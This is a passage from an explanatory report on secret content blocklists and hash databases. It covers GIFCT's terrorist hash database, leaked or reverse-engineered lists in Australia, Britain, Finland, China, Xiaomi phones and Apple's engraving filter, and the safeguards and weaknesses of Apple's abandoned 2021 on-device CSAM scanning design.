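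Almost everyone BSR consulted wanted outsiders to review the database, but it contains no videos or pictures to review. One proposal was for every contributing company to keep its originals for inspectors. Another was to store them in a central archive, which some people thought would be too tempting a target for thieves. The third and easiest was to compare the hashes with Tech Against Terrorism's collection of known terrorist content. This could confirm many correct entries, but a hash without a match might be either a mistake or a terrorist video missing from the collection.

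GIFCT has mostly relied on its members to check the database. In 2022 it asked several of them to sample hashes they had contributed themselves, and they reported no significant errors. GIFCT gave neither the sample size nor an error rate. In 2024 START, a terrorism research consortium, led a review of the database and its taxonomy. The review drew on sessions with members and with experts from six government and civil-society organisations, so it was more independent, but it was not a file-by-file audit like the one Concentrix did for NCMEC.

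Members can also comment on each other's entries. By late 2022 they had commented on 34,014 hashes, or 1.63% of the total, and disagreed with about 2,000 (6%) of those. GIFCT warned against applying the 6% rate to the whole database, because members had not chosen the hashes at random. By the end of 2025 the share with feedback was still only about 2%. Feedback can get mistaken entries removed. In one case, a company questioned two hashes that turned out to represent a music video with nothing violent, graphic or explicit in it, and the contributor removed them.

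The musicians could hardly have found that mistake themselves. GIFCT requires its members to hear appeals from users, but there is no shared process for appealing an entry in the database, so a successful appeal applies only on the platform that granted it. At the time, only the company that had added a hash could remove it, so BSR suggested that the database automatically suspend any hash that enough members dispute.

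The commissioned assessment is one of GIFCT's better replies to its critics. GIFCT paid for it, but BSR kept editorial control, and GIFCT published the full text and responded to each of its 47 recommendations. GIFCT's *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (May 2026) added a framework for assessing risks and announced a five-year review of progress. But BSR looked mainly at future risks and did not examine what individual members did with the hashes, so its study cannot show how often they removed lawful content.

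The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises a discussion at the group, which promotes free expression and privacy in the technology industry. It credits GIFCT with real safeguards but repeats many of the earlier concerns, including weak redress and the risk that governments will push for wider use. One participant still thought human rights would probably be at greater risk without such databases. That may well be right for videos like the Christchurch attacker's, which thousands of people tried to spread, but the argument is weaker for the vaguer entries.

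### Open rules and closed entries

GIFCT expanded its database openly. It has published the main changes to its taxonomy and the reasons for them, and it announced the 2021 expansion before putting it into effect. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* publicly invited the 2024 group to "put forward suggestions for expansion". The move towards behavioural labels is the least clear step, but GIFCT has publicly described it as a shift to a more flexible framework.

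An outsider can read the rule on glorification but cannot find out which speeches or songs a member company has listed under it. If a member stretched the rule, the published totals would barely change, and only another member with a matching file would be likely to notice. Public rules therefore limit this kind of expansion only as far as members check one another's entries, and they have commented on about one hash in fifty.

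GIFCT members may next share more than hashes of files. In *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*, Gilmour (2026) reported for GIFCT that a group of members' investigators wanted to share "non-hashed" signals, with safeguards and advice from human-rights specialists. The Global Network Initiative lists web addresses and usernames as examples of such signals. GIFCT has drawn up a new confidentiality agreement to prepare for more kinds of sharing. Errors could then do more harm, because a wrong username could bring a person under suspicion on every platform that receives it, rather than just block one picture or video as a wrong hash does.

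## What secret lists contained when outsiders read them

Outsiders still cannot read GIFCT's database, but they have read a few other secret lists. Someone leaked the Australian list, researchers unscrambled a list inside a Chinese computer program, and a Canadian group reconstructed part of an Apple list by submitting half a million words and phrases to Apple's website. These lists held web addresses or words instead of hashes, so readers could see directly what was banned.

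Some of the entries that did not belong were errors, which the curator would have removed on a second look. Others were deliberate but fell outside the curator's announced purpose. Political censorship, the blocking of criticism or of subjects that a government dislikes, often goes beyond the announced purpose too, though in some countries the law openly demands it. Extra reviewers can catch errors, but they won't remove an entry that the curator wants to keep.

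### A dentist on the Australian list

In early 2009 the Australian government planned to make internet providers block web pages on a list that ACMA, the communications regulator, already kept. ACMA gave the list to the makers of approved filtering software and hardly anyone else. The campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA) had requested it under freedom-of-information law without success, according to EFA's *Leaked government blacklist confirms worst fears*.

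That March, WikiLeaks published what it said was the list. The leaked list had some 2,395 web pages, according to Packet Storm's *WikiLeaks Exposes Australian Web Blacklist*. The leak reportedly came from a company that ran a web filter, and Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked* reported that the list had over 1,000 more pages than the government had admitted to.

Many entries were for child abuse, extreme violence or bestiality. Others were for ordinary pornography, poker sites, YouTube videos, Wikipedia entries, two bus companies, a tour operator, a dog boarding kennel and a dentist in Queensland.

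ACMA probably listed the pornography and poker sites deliberately. EFA had expected most of the list to concern something other than child abuse, but OpenNet Initiative's *Dentist's website on leaked blacklist* (2009) notes that politicians had originally promoted the national filter as a measure against illegal content only. The bus companies and the dentist look like errors, though they may have been correct entries at first. Colin Jacobs, EFA's vice-chair, allowed that hackers might have defaced some of the sites before ACMA listed them. Such an entry becomes wrong once the owner cleans up the site, but the owner can hardly ask for its removal without knowing that it exists.

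Stephen Conroy, the communications minister, denied that this was ACMA's list. EFA then added a correction to its press release, saying that the leaked file seemed to combine ACMA's entries with others that the filter company had chosen. That would explain the extra thousand pages and make the company responsible for some of the mistakes. However, *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern* (Gelineau, 2009) reported that a manager at the dentist's office said ACMA had confirmed the listing. If she was right, the company's additions cannot account for all of the mistakes. The file did not show who had banned each page, so even readers who had the whole list could not tell ACMA's decisions from the filter company's.

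Conroy responded that any Australian involved in publishing the list risked prosecution, and Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Answering a few questions about the leaked blacklist* warned that they could face up to ten years in prison. ACMA had already threatened the company that hosted an internet forum because a forum member had linked to a listed page. Such links carried fines of $11,000 a day, according to ZDNet's *Wikileaks spills ACMA blacklist*, so a company could be fined for linking to a page on a list it was not allowed to read. The government did not drop its plan for a compulsory filter until 2012.

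### An album cover on the British list

Three months before the Australian leak, one entry on the IWF's list of web addresses became public by accident. On 5 December 2008 the IWF listed a Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions. The original cover shows a naked young girl. A member of the public had reported the page, and the IWF judged that the picture might be illegal under British law.

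People discovered the entry because the block had a side effect. Several large internet providers blocked the one article by sending all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering machines, which made a large share of British readers appear to be using a handful of connections. Wikipedia's volunteers could no longer tell vandals from anyone else, so they stopped many people from editing, and the complaints soon led them to the IWF. People who only tried to read the article often saw an ordinary error message, which gave them no reason to suspect a block.

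The IWF upheld its decision when Wikipedia's operators appealed, but reversed it on 9 December, citing the picture's age and wide availability. It did not declare the picture lawful. This mistake therefore differed from listing a dentist, because the analysts had arguably applied the legal definition correctly. The IWF changed its mind about whether blocking an encyclopedia page did any good.

The correction took only four days, but it depended on the site's popularity and a clumsy blocking method. If the IWF had listed a little-known collector's page about the same album, the owner might never have found out.

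### A critic on the Finnish police list

In 2006 Finland passed a law that let the police keep a secret list of foreign child pornography websites that internet providers could block. Matti Nikki, a software developer, worked out some of the blocked addresses by testing which sites the filter stopped. He published them on his site, along with criticism of the system. The police added Nikki's site to the list in February 2008, as EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, reported in *Finland* (2011).

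The police also questioned Nikki, and prosecutors considered charging him with distributing child pornography but did not, according to EDRi. When he asked the police to take his site off the list, they refused. In May 2009 the Helsinki Administrative Court ruled that he could not appeal the listing. The group Electronic Frontier Finland (Effi) complained in *Finland violates civil liberties without right of appeal* (2009) that the police could now add anything to the list without giving its owner a hearing.

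Nikki eventually got a hearing, and in 2011 the same court ruled that the police could not list any Finnish websites. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed on 26 August 2013. It held that a site with links to blocked pages helped spread child pornography and that there were grounds for listing it, according to WILMap's *Supreme Administrative Court, Lapsiporno.info, KHO 2013:136, August 26, 2013* (2013), an entry in a Stanford database of internet law.

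People still disagree about whether this was censorship. The court had a point, because a collection of working links to abuse material can help offenders whatever its author intended. But the police blocked Nikki's arguments along with his links, and those links were the main evidence that people outside the police had for checking the list. The law was also meant for foreign sites that the police could not close, whereas Nikki was in Finland and the police had already interviewed him. Even on the court's reading, few people would have expected such an entry from the law's stated purpose, and its legality took five and a half years to settle.

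In a similar case, ACMA added the WikiLeaks page containing Denmark's blocklist to Australia's own list. A readable list of banned addresses is also a directory of banned material, so a curator has a legitimate reason to ban it. As a result, people who try to show that a list contains mistakes can have their own pages banned.

### Green Dam's political terms and its updates

The Chinese government ordered that every personal computer sold in the country from 1 July 2009 include a program called Green Dam, with the stated purpose of protecting children from harmful material. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009), three computer scientists at the University of Michigan, downloaded the program and described how it worked in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*. It blocked listed web addresses, checked for pictures with large areas of bare skin, and monitored what people typed in other programs.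 If someone typed a banned phrase, Green Dam closed the program they were using.

The makers had scrambled the word lists and address lists with a method that needed no key, so the researchers could reverse it. The word lists included obscenities and political phrases, such as references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has outlawed. Another list, named FalunWord.lib, was not scrambled. Its name shows that the political entries were deliberate censorship rather than errors or a loose reading of child protection. The government had announced a different purpose for the product.

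Some of the address lists came from CyberSitter, an American filtering program. The researchers found a configuration file that still pointed to CyberSitter's website for downloads, and a 2004 CyberSitter news bulletin that someone had apparently copied along with the lists. Chinese computers were therefore about to block some sites that an American company had chosen years earlier for its own customers.

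Green Dam's makers could also change the lists after installation. Users could fetch new lists by clicking a button or have the program fetch them automatically. The updates travelled over an unencrypted connection, and because of a programming flaw, anyone able to impersonate the update server could have taken control of the computer by sending a specially written list.

The researchers published their report on 11 June 2009, and within about a day the makers issued an update that changed the lists in three ways:

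- It stopped using the CyberSitter lists. The program now relied on another list of more than 6,000 lines, only five of which also appeared in CyberSitter's.
- It added three addresses to that list. Two were pornographic sites, and the third was hosting instructions for resetting Green Dam's password.
- It removed 603 entries from a separate list of trusted sites that the filter left alone.

The password site's only connection to protecting children from pornography was that it helped people switch the filter off. Blocking it protected the blocking system itself, as the Finnish and Australian entries did. Removing the trusted sites exposed them to filtering for the first time without adding anything to the blocklist, so an auditor who compared only the old and new blocklists would have missed the change.

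Li, Chan and colleagues report in *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software* that the government shelved compulsory installation in the face of intense international media attention. Much of that attention concerned the security flaws, so it is hard to say how much the political terms contributed. Outsiders could still read the address lists of a later version, because a University of New Mexico team published a program that decrypts them, as the university's *Censorship Analysis* shows.

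### The disputed list in Xiaomi phones

Readers agreed about what Green Dam's lists were for, but they disagreed about a list in phones made by the Chinese company Xiaomi. *Assessment of cybersecurity of mobile devices supporting 5G technology sold in Lithuania* (2021), by Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre, describes tests on a Xiaomi Mi 10T. Seven of the phone's factory-installed apps, including the web browser and the music player, downloaded a file called MiAdBlacklistConfig from a server in Singapore.

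The file's 449 Chinese entries included "Free Tibet", "Long live Taiwan's independence" and "89 Democracy Movement", a reference to the Tiananmen Square protests. They also included the names of armed groups, such as al-Qaida in the Islamic Maghreb, and ordinary phrases such as "Women's Committee". The Centre concluded that the phone could search incoming content for these terms and hide anything that contained them. Xiaomi had switched the function off in the European Union, but the Centre warned that the company could turn it on remotely. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence added that the phones were still receiving new versions of the list. A deputy minister advised Lithuanians to get rid of their Chinese phones.

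Code reproduced in the Centre's own report supports a less alarming reading. The code searches an advertisement's title and then its text for each listed word, and blocks the advertisement if it finds one. XDA Developers, a website for people who modify phones, noticed this and argued that the Centre had found an advertising filter. It counted 2,210 records, including "download bollywood song" and the names of Xiaomi's own products, as Smith (2021) reported in *Xiaomi phones seem to have a built-in ‘censorship’ blacklist*. This count and the Centre's may both be right, since the phones regularly replaced the file. Xiaomi said that it had never blocked its users' searches, calls, browsing or messages.

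On 6 January 2022 Taiwan's communications regulator published a test of the version of the same model sold in Taiwan. It found that the software targeted a long list of politically sensitive terms and could stop the phone from connecting to related websites, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Xiaomi also denied this. On 13 January Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said that it had not found "any anomalies that would require further investigation or other measures" (Reuters, 2022). The BSI had spent months examining several Xiaomi devices, but it gave this result in reply to a press question, according to Europe.Table's *Accusations against Xiaomi* (2022).

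The German and Lithuanian findings conflict less than the headlines suggested. If the function was off in Germany too, the BSI could have seen the same file and decided that it needed no action. The BSI's statement does not rule out a list. The Taiwanese finding conflicts more directly with Xiaomi's account, unless the regulator was describing blocked advertisements that would have led to those websites.

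This was probably an advertising filter with political terms in it. The published code supports that reading, and neither the Lithuanian nor the German investigation found a phone that had blocked its owner's messages or browsing. The terms are still political, because somebody decided that an advertisement should not mention a free Tibet. But the list alone proves little, because the same 449 phrases could censor a person's reading or only block certain advertisements, depending on code that most readers of the list never saw.

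The warning about remote activation was true, but it applies more widely than the Centre implied, because any manufacturer that can update a phone's software can add a filter. The change is quicker and harder to notice when the phone already has a list and working code to match words against it.

### Apple's engraving filter

Apple lets customers have a short message engraved on an iPad or on an AirTag, a small tracking device, but its website refuses certain words. The list is on Apple's servers, so researchers could not extract it as they had with Green Dam. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, worked it out by trial and error for *Engrave Danger* (2021). The researchers had collected 505,902 words and phrases from other companies' and programmers' blocklists, mostly for Chinese apps. They submitted each one to Apple's websites for six regions and recorded the refusals.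 When Apple refused a phrase, their software removed characters from either end until it isolated the part that caused the refusal.

The researchers found 1,105 rules, 1,045 of them for mainland China. Of the mainland rules, 458 were political, including ones that blocked the words for "human rights" and "politics". Apple applied 174 of the political rules in Hong Kong and 29 in Taiwan, which the Chinese government does not control. They found no political rules for Japan, Canada or the United States.

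Some blocks were also plain errors. One customer complained that Apple would not engrave "banner". The filter ignored missing Es and doubled Ns to catch creative spellings, so it treated "banner" as a version of "beaner", an insult for Mexicans.

Other entries made no sense for engravings. Apple refused ten names with the surname Zhang, most of them with no clear political significance, the address of a pop singer's fan site that had closed by 2005, and insults aimed at the staff of an online game. Citizen Lab found these entries in older lists from a Chinese live-streaming program and a mobile game, within long sequences that Apple also banned almost in full. Two companies might independently ban the same word, but they are very unlikely to ban the same 50 in a row. The researchers compared this to rolling 50 dice and getting all sixes, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁹. Apple had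 evidently copied its entries from these lists or from a common ancestor.

The copying probably also explains the political rules in Taiwan. Every Chinese-language rule for Taiwan also applied in Hong Kong, and every one for Hong Kong also applied in mainland China. The Taiwan and Hong Kong lists even banned words in simplified characters, which Apple's engraving service did not accept in either region. Somebody seems to have started with the mainland list and deleted too few entries for the other two regions. If so, customers in Taiwan could not engrave "Falun Gong" because somebody carelessly left a political rule from the mainland list in theirs.

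Jane Horvath, Apple's chief privacy officer, replied to the researchers by letter the day before they published. Horvath (2021) wrote that Apple had no single global list, that its teams assessed local laws and customs, and that curation was largely manual. She also wrote that "no third parties or government agencies" had been involved. That may be true of the people who made the decisions, but it is hard to reconcile with entries copied from other companies' lists. Apple may not have known where its entries came from.

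Citizen Lab repeated the test in February 2022. Its report *Engrave Condition* (2022) found that Apple had removed 31 rules in Taiwan, 29 of them political, but had kept the political rules in Hong Kong. The other two rules blocked the single characters for "central" and "feces", which caught too many harmless phrases, and Apple had dropped them in Hong Kong too. Apple had revised the Hong Kong list after learning about its political entries, so carelessness no longer explains why they remained. The researchers knew of no Hong Kong law requiring such a filter. They thought it plausible that Apple wanted to please the Chinese government, but they had no direct evidence of its motive.

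Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) acknowledges that its method probably missed some rules, and a larger set of test words did uncover more in 2022. The method also works only if the tester can see the result of each test. Apple's website immediately showed customers when it would not engrave a message, so anyone could test it half a million times. A scanner that silently reports matches to a company shows the user no result, so researchers would learn nothing by testing it this way.

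### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange concluded from the Australian list that secret censorship systems were "invariably corrupted". According to Boing Boing (2009), he cited Thailand, whose blocklist had started as a measure against child pornography but contained more than 1,200 sites classified as criticising the royal family. If the figure is right, Thailand is a clearer case of scope expansion than any of the others. But Assange chose the example to make his point, so it doesn't show that such systems are invariably corrupted.

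The other cases reached the public in similar ways. Nikki was already campaigning against the Finnish list when he tested it. The Michigan team examined Green Dam because the government was about to put it on every new computer. Lithuania investigated three Chinese manufacturers that it said other countries had already identified as a risk. Citizen Lab tested Apple with words banned on other Chinese lists, a method suited to finding political entries but not to estimating their share. A list that nobody suspects is less likely to attract a leaker or a research team. If someone reads it and finds nothing wrong, the result may get as little attention as the BSI's one-sentence statement.

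The published examples don't reliably show what share of even one list was wrong. Reporters named a handful of harmless businesses among the 2,395 pages on the Australian list, but they were looking for striking examples, so the true share of errors could have been well under 1% or many times that.

The selection also leaves out mistakes. Curators correct some before anyone outside hears of them, and others last for years because the people affected see only an error message. The Wikipedia entry became known because it disrupted a famous website, but nobody knows how many equally doubtful entries on the same list caused no disruption.

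Measuring a list's error rate requires checking the whole list or a random sample of it, as Concentrix did for NCMEC. The low rate Concentrix found can't be generalized to the lists in these cases, because a web page can change after a curator lists it, while a hash always refers to the same picture. "Politically sensitive" is also a far looser category than child sexual abuse. Audits are subject to selection bias too, because an auditor of abuse images needs the curator's permission, and curators who expect a good result are the most likely to give it.

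## Apple's 2021 plan to match only hashes supplied from two jurisdictions

In August 2021 Apple proposed a CSAM scanner that would use a hash only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had each supplied it, so that no single government could plant an entry. The Finnish police and the makers of Green Dam, by contrast, could add entries to their lists without anyone else's agreement. Apple never launched the scanner, but it published enough about the design for outsiders to work out which kinds of tampering the rule would have stopped.

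### How a photo would have led to a report

The scanner was for photos on their way to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. If people turned iCloud Photos off, their phones would not hash any pictures. The main steps come from Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and from the longer *Security Threat Model Review* that Apple (2021) released about a week later:

1. Child-safety organisations hash their images with NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash function, and send Apple the hashes. Apple never receives the images.
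2. Apple encrypts the hashes and builds them into the operating system.
3. Before a photo uploads, the phone hashes it and compares the result with the list. The phone then attaches a "safety voucher", an encrypted packet that contains the photo's hash and a small copy of the photo.
4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account passes a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches.
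5. The servers check the small copies with a second, different perceptual hash, and Apple's staff look at the ones that still match.
6. If the staff see CSAM, they disable the account and report it to NCMEC. The user can appeal to get the account back.

Apple needed the threshold of 30 matches because NeuralHash can produce false matches. When Apple compared 100 million innocent photographs with hashes from NCMEC's collection, it found three. It then assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, about one in a hundred people with 10,000 photos would have at least one false match. But a library would need roughly six million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion, the limit Apple had set for wrongly flagging an account.

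That calculation treats errors as independent, which is doubtful because people often take many similar photos of the same scene. The privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis also objected in Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* that 100 million photos was a small test. WhatsApp's users were already uploading 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017. Still, the error rate would have to be far higher than Apple assumed before many innocent people reached 30 matches by accident.

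### Checking a photo against an unreadable list

Apple wanted to hide the list from the phone's owner and to hide photos that did not match from itself. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of private set intersection that does both. The real protocol uses points on an elliptic curve, but a toy version with ordinary numbers shows how it works. Every result in it is the remainder after division by 101.

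- Apple picks a secret number, 7. A forbidden picture has the hash 20. Apple multiplies the two to get 140, which leaves a remainder of 39, and puts 39 in a table on every phone. It also sends the phones a helper value, which here is 7 × 1 = 7.
- A phone hashes a photo, and the hash determines which cell of the table to use. Suppose it is the cell that contains 39. The phone picks two random numbers, 3 and 5. It computes 3 × 39 + 5 × 7 = 152, which leaves 51, and locks the voucher with 51 as the key. It then sends Apple the voucher and one more number: 3 times the photo's hash, plus 5.
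- Apple multiplies that number by its secret 7. If the photo's hash is 20, the phone sent 65, and 7 × 65 = 455, which leaves 51. The voucher opens. If the photo's hash is 30, the phone sent 95, and 7 × 95 = 665, which leaves 59. That is the wrong key, so the voucher stays locked.

The phone does the same thing whether or not a photo matches, so neither the phone nor its owner can determine the result. In the simplified version, Apple's secret can be worked out from the helper value, but nobody has a practical way to do this on an elliptic curve.

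Each voucher would have a second layer of encryption. Every matching voucher would contain one piece of the key to that layer, and Apple's servers could reconstruct the key only when they had more pieces than the threshold. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers that looked like matches, so that Apple could not count the real matches in an account below the threshold.

This design ruled out the trial-and-error testing that Citizen Lab used on Apple's engraving filter. Someone who suspected that Apple's scanner banned a certain cartoon could hash the cartoon but could not look the hash up, and uploading the cartoon would produce no visible result. Bhowmick and colleagues intended a phone's owner to learn nothing about the list except its size. Any assurance about the contents therefore had to come from how Apple put the list together.

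### Two lists and one planted entry

Apple first said only that the scanner's hashes would come from NCMEC "and other child safety organizations". It published the two-jurisdiction rule on 13 August, eight days after announcing the scanner. Lewis took the rule as a significant change made under pressure, though Apple may have planned it from the start. She quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said that "the *only limiting principle* is how much heat Apple can tolerate".

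Apple accepted that an organisation supplying hashes might include a wrong one, by mistake or because someone forced it to. Apple could not catch a wrong hash itself because it was not allowed to have the images, so it planned to keep only hashes that appeared on the lists of at least two organisations "not under the control of the same government".

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, each have a child-safety organisation. Northland's government wants to find people who have a certain photograph of a protest, so it orders its organisation to add the photograph's hash, e8, to its list.

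| Hash | What the picture shows | On Northland's list | On Southland's list | On people's phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | Abuse | Yes | No | No |
| 7c | Abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 91 | Abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| b3 | Abuse | No | Yes | No |
| e8 | A protest | Yes | No | No |

Apple keeps 7c and 91 and discards the other three, which removes the planted entry even though nobody has noticed it. Northland's government gains nothing by ordering a second organisation in Northland to add e8, because Apple discards hashes that come from only one jurisdiction. The rule also removes many honest mistakes, since two organisations are unlikely to mislabel the same picture. It would help less with borderline pictures, such as those of a 19-year-old who looks 16, because analysts in both countries may make the same mistake.

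The rule would make the scanner miss some real abuse images, including those represented by hashes 4a and b3. If Northland's analysts discover a new image, phones cannot detect it until Southland's organisation has it too. The rule also tends to limit the scanner to the narrower legal definition, because a picture that is illegal in only one of the countries is unlikely to be on both lists.

Under Apple's rule, deleting an entry is much easier than adding one. Two organisations must supply a hash to put it on people's phones, but either can remove it by leaving it off its next list. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, consider it sensible to assume that at least one person who helps manage these databases has a sexual interest in children. Such a person at either organisation could stop iPhones everywhere from detecting pictures of their choice.

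### Ways around the rule

The rule fails if Southland's government cooperates and adds e8 to its list too. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. Apple could accept the list, or reject it and redefine what counts as a separate jurisdiction. Friendly democracies could cooperate too. Eric Rescorla, an engineer at Mozilla, suggested in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* that governments might add each other's images to their lists, perhaps through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

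Each organisation Apple added would increase the number of pairs that could plant an entry, because a hash is kept if it appears on any two lists. Two organisations form only one pair, but ten in ten countries form 45. Apple could reply that it would choose the organisations and had no need to choose one in Belarus. That is a good reply while there are only two or three, but Apple would have reasons to add more. The scanner would then find more abuse images, and governments might insist that their own organisations take part.

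Copying would defeat the rule without any conspiracy. If Southland's organisation imports Northland's list to save time, e8 is on both lists and Apple keeps it. Curators do share their work, and NCMEC has hosted the IWF's hashes since 2019. The problem is smaller than it might seem because NeuralHash was Apple's own function, so an organisation could not convert another's PhotoDNA hashes into the right format. It would need the pictures or the other organisation's NeuralHashes. Apple required the organisations to submit their entries independently, but did not explain how it would check that they had.

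An attacker could also deceive both organisations by circulating an abuse image altered to have the protest photograph's NeuralHash, e8. Analysts in both countries would then list it in good faith. This was a practical concern because people extracted a version of NeuralHash from iPhone software that August. According to Abelson and colleagues, within 48 hours of the code's publication anonymous programmers had made images that matched the hashes of chosen pictures. The two-jurisdiction rule would not prevent this attack, but Apple's second hash probably would. The altered image and the protest photograph would be very unlikely to share that hash too, and Apple planned to keep the second hash function secret.

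The simplest way for a government to get around the two-jurisdiction rule is to order Apple to change it. Abelson and colleagues point out that Apple could stop applying the rule in one country or everywhere, and they give two examples of the company yielding to governments. It moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company, and in September 2021 it removed a voting app associated with the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store.

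It is unclear whether Apple had found a second organisation. Its design documents name only NCMEC, and its published tests used only NCMEC's hashes. In August 2021, Rescorla asked which organisation outside the United States would take part. Abelson and colleagues mention the IWF only as an example of a suitable one. Outsiders therefore never had two actual curators whose independence they could examine.

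### What users and auditors could have checked

Apple promised to publish a root hash of the encrypted list for each version of its operating systems. People could compare it with the root hash shown in their phone's settings. Apple also said that it sent everyone the same signed software, so it could not give one person a different list.

Matching root hashes would show only that everyone had the same list. If both organisations had supplied e8, the hash of the protest photograph, the root hashes would still match, and everyone's phone would scan for that photograph.

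Even the assurance that everyone has the same list depends on trusting the phone. Rescorla noted that the phone calculates the root hash it displays, so a compromised phone could display the correct hash while using a different list. Apple's solution was for security researchers to inspect the code, but most of it is not public, so they have to reconstruct how it works from the finished program. Inspecting the standard software also doesn't prove what is running on a particular phone.

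A single worldwide list does not guarantee that Apple treats everyone the same. Apple planned to ship the same software everywhere but start scanning only in the United States, so the system could clearly behave differently in different countries. Rescorla suggested that Apple could put every country's forbidden pictures on one list and then sort the matches by country on its servers. Those pictures would still have to meet the two-jurisdiction rule, unless Apple abandoned it.

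The most important check was an outside audit. Each organisation would give the auditor a statement that, without revealing the hashes, identified the exact list it had sent to Apple. In a secure room on its campus, Apple would then prove that it had built the phone's list only from the overlap between those lists. The audit would reveal whether Apple had added a hash that neither organisation had supplied. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*, Apple told its shop staff in a memo that an independent auditor would review the system.

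The auditor would never see a picture, however, and so could not discover that e8 showed a protest. Concentrix's moderators later looked at every file on NCMEC's list, but they did not report checking that the hashes matched those files. If auditors had done both Apple's audit and a review of the files at every participating organisation, a planted entry would have been hard to hide. *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, 2026) notes that Apple never specified the details of its audit. Cryptographers have since designed stronger proofs that do not require a visit to Apple's campus.

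### The case for Apple's design

Supporters of the plan could say that a planted hash would achieve very little by itself. If Northland and Southland both list e8, the hash of the protest photograph, a person who has the photograph has only one match, and Apple cannot open the voucher. The governments would have to plant hashes of more than 30 pictures and hope that someone had uploaded them all. Even then, Apple's reviewers would see protest photographs instead of child abuse. They would not report the account, and they would refer the matter to Apple's engineers, who might discover the tampering.

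Apple argued that secretly changing the list would not be enough to get an innocent person reported, because someone would also have to tell its reviewers which other pictures to look for and force them to file reports. Apple promised to refuse any request to add images other than child sexual abuse material to the list or to have its reviewers report them.

Apple also argued that scanning on the phone was easier to check than scanning on a server. Craig Federighi, its head of software, said that researchers could look at the phone's software and notice if Apple had widened the scan, according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021). He had a point, because a company that scans on its own servers can change its list, its threshold or the folders it searches without its customers being able to find out. Apple proposed to publish its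 threshold and tie each change in the list to a software update.

Abelson and colleagues credited Apple with publishing its design before deploying it and with employing some of the best people in the field, but they objected that Apple controlled all the remaining safeguards. It could lower the threshold, give its reviewers new instructions or extend the scan to photos that people never upload. A government that could force Apple to accept a list could also force it to make these changes. Once the scanner existed, Apple could no longer tell such a government that it had no tool for searching people's phones, only that it had promised not to use the tool that way.

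Both sides were right about different threats. Apple's design would have protected well against a dishonest employee, a hacked curator or a single government acting in secret. It would have protected much less against a government that could openly pass a law and close a large market to Apple.

Canetti and colleagues also found a weakness in the threshold that apparently nobody had discussed publicly since the announcement. Apple encrypts stored photos so that identical files produce identical encrypted files, which lets it save space by keeping one copy. Suppose Alice has a single forbidden picture, and Bob has the same file along with 30 other forbidden pictures. When Bob's account crosses the threshold, Apple can open his matching pictures. It can then see that Alice has stored the same encrypted file, although her account is far below the threshold.

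This would work only if Alice's and Bob's copies were identical, but it breaks Apple's promise to learn nothing about the matching pictures of someone below the threshold. It also makes planting a single entry more useful, because an official could deliberately push an account over the threshold by filling it with planted pictures. For a well-known protest photograph, the authorities would not need the scanner, because they could give Apple the file and ask who had stored an identical copy.

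### One agreed list instead of an overlap

The most detailed defence of on-device scanning came from two British intelligence officials. Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at its parent agency, GCHQ. Writing in their own names and not stating government policy, they found no reason why on-device scanning could not be safe in many of the situations that services face.

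Levy and Robinson accepted that people might tamper with the list. They considered pressure from governments, dishonest insiders and the possibility that a regulator with wider duties might use the list "legally but covertly" to find terrorist images. They would deal with these risks in three steps:

- The world's child-protection charities agree on a single list and publish its root hash.
- The software refuses to check a picture unless the list it is using matches that root hash.
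- Outside auditors examine the list and confirm that it contains only child sexual abuse images.

The last step addresses the main gap in Apple's audit, because someone other than the curator would look at what the hashes represent. Laws in many countries would currently prevent this, but Levy and Robinson thought those barriers would be fairly easy to overcome. The Concentrix audit suggests they were right, at least about the United States.

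Agreeing on one list would also let the scanner find images that only one charity had discovered, which Apple's rule would have excluded. But it could remove the protection that Apple got from comparing separate lists, because if every charity accepts the others' entries, a government needs to corrupt only one of them. This risk would depend largely on whether each charity had to examine a picture before agreeing to it, which Levy and Robinson did not settle. They acknowledged that the public would still have to place some trust in the charities.

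They also relied heavily on human review. Even if NCMEC were corrupt, they argued, it would have to both alter the list and see the matches, which the company's moderators would review first. They also knew of no law in an oppressive country that could compel NCMEC or the IWF to add a picture. This is reassuring about those two charities, but Abelson and colleagues worried mainly about governments pressuring Apple or setting up their own curators.

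### Why Apple dropped the plan

More than 90 organisations signed an open letter asking Apple to abandon the plan, Urban Justice Center reported. They feared that governments would use the scanner for censorship. EFF, an American digital-rights group, delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures. CEPA's *Weighing Child Safety and Privacy* concluded from the open letter that Apple had not found the right solution, although its writer had applauded the original announcement.

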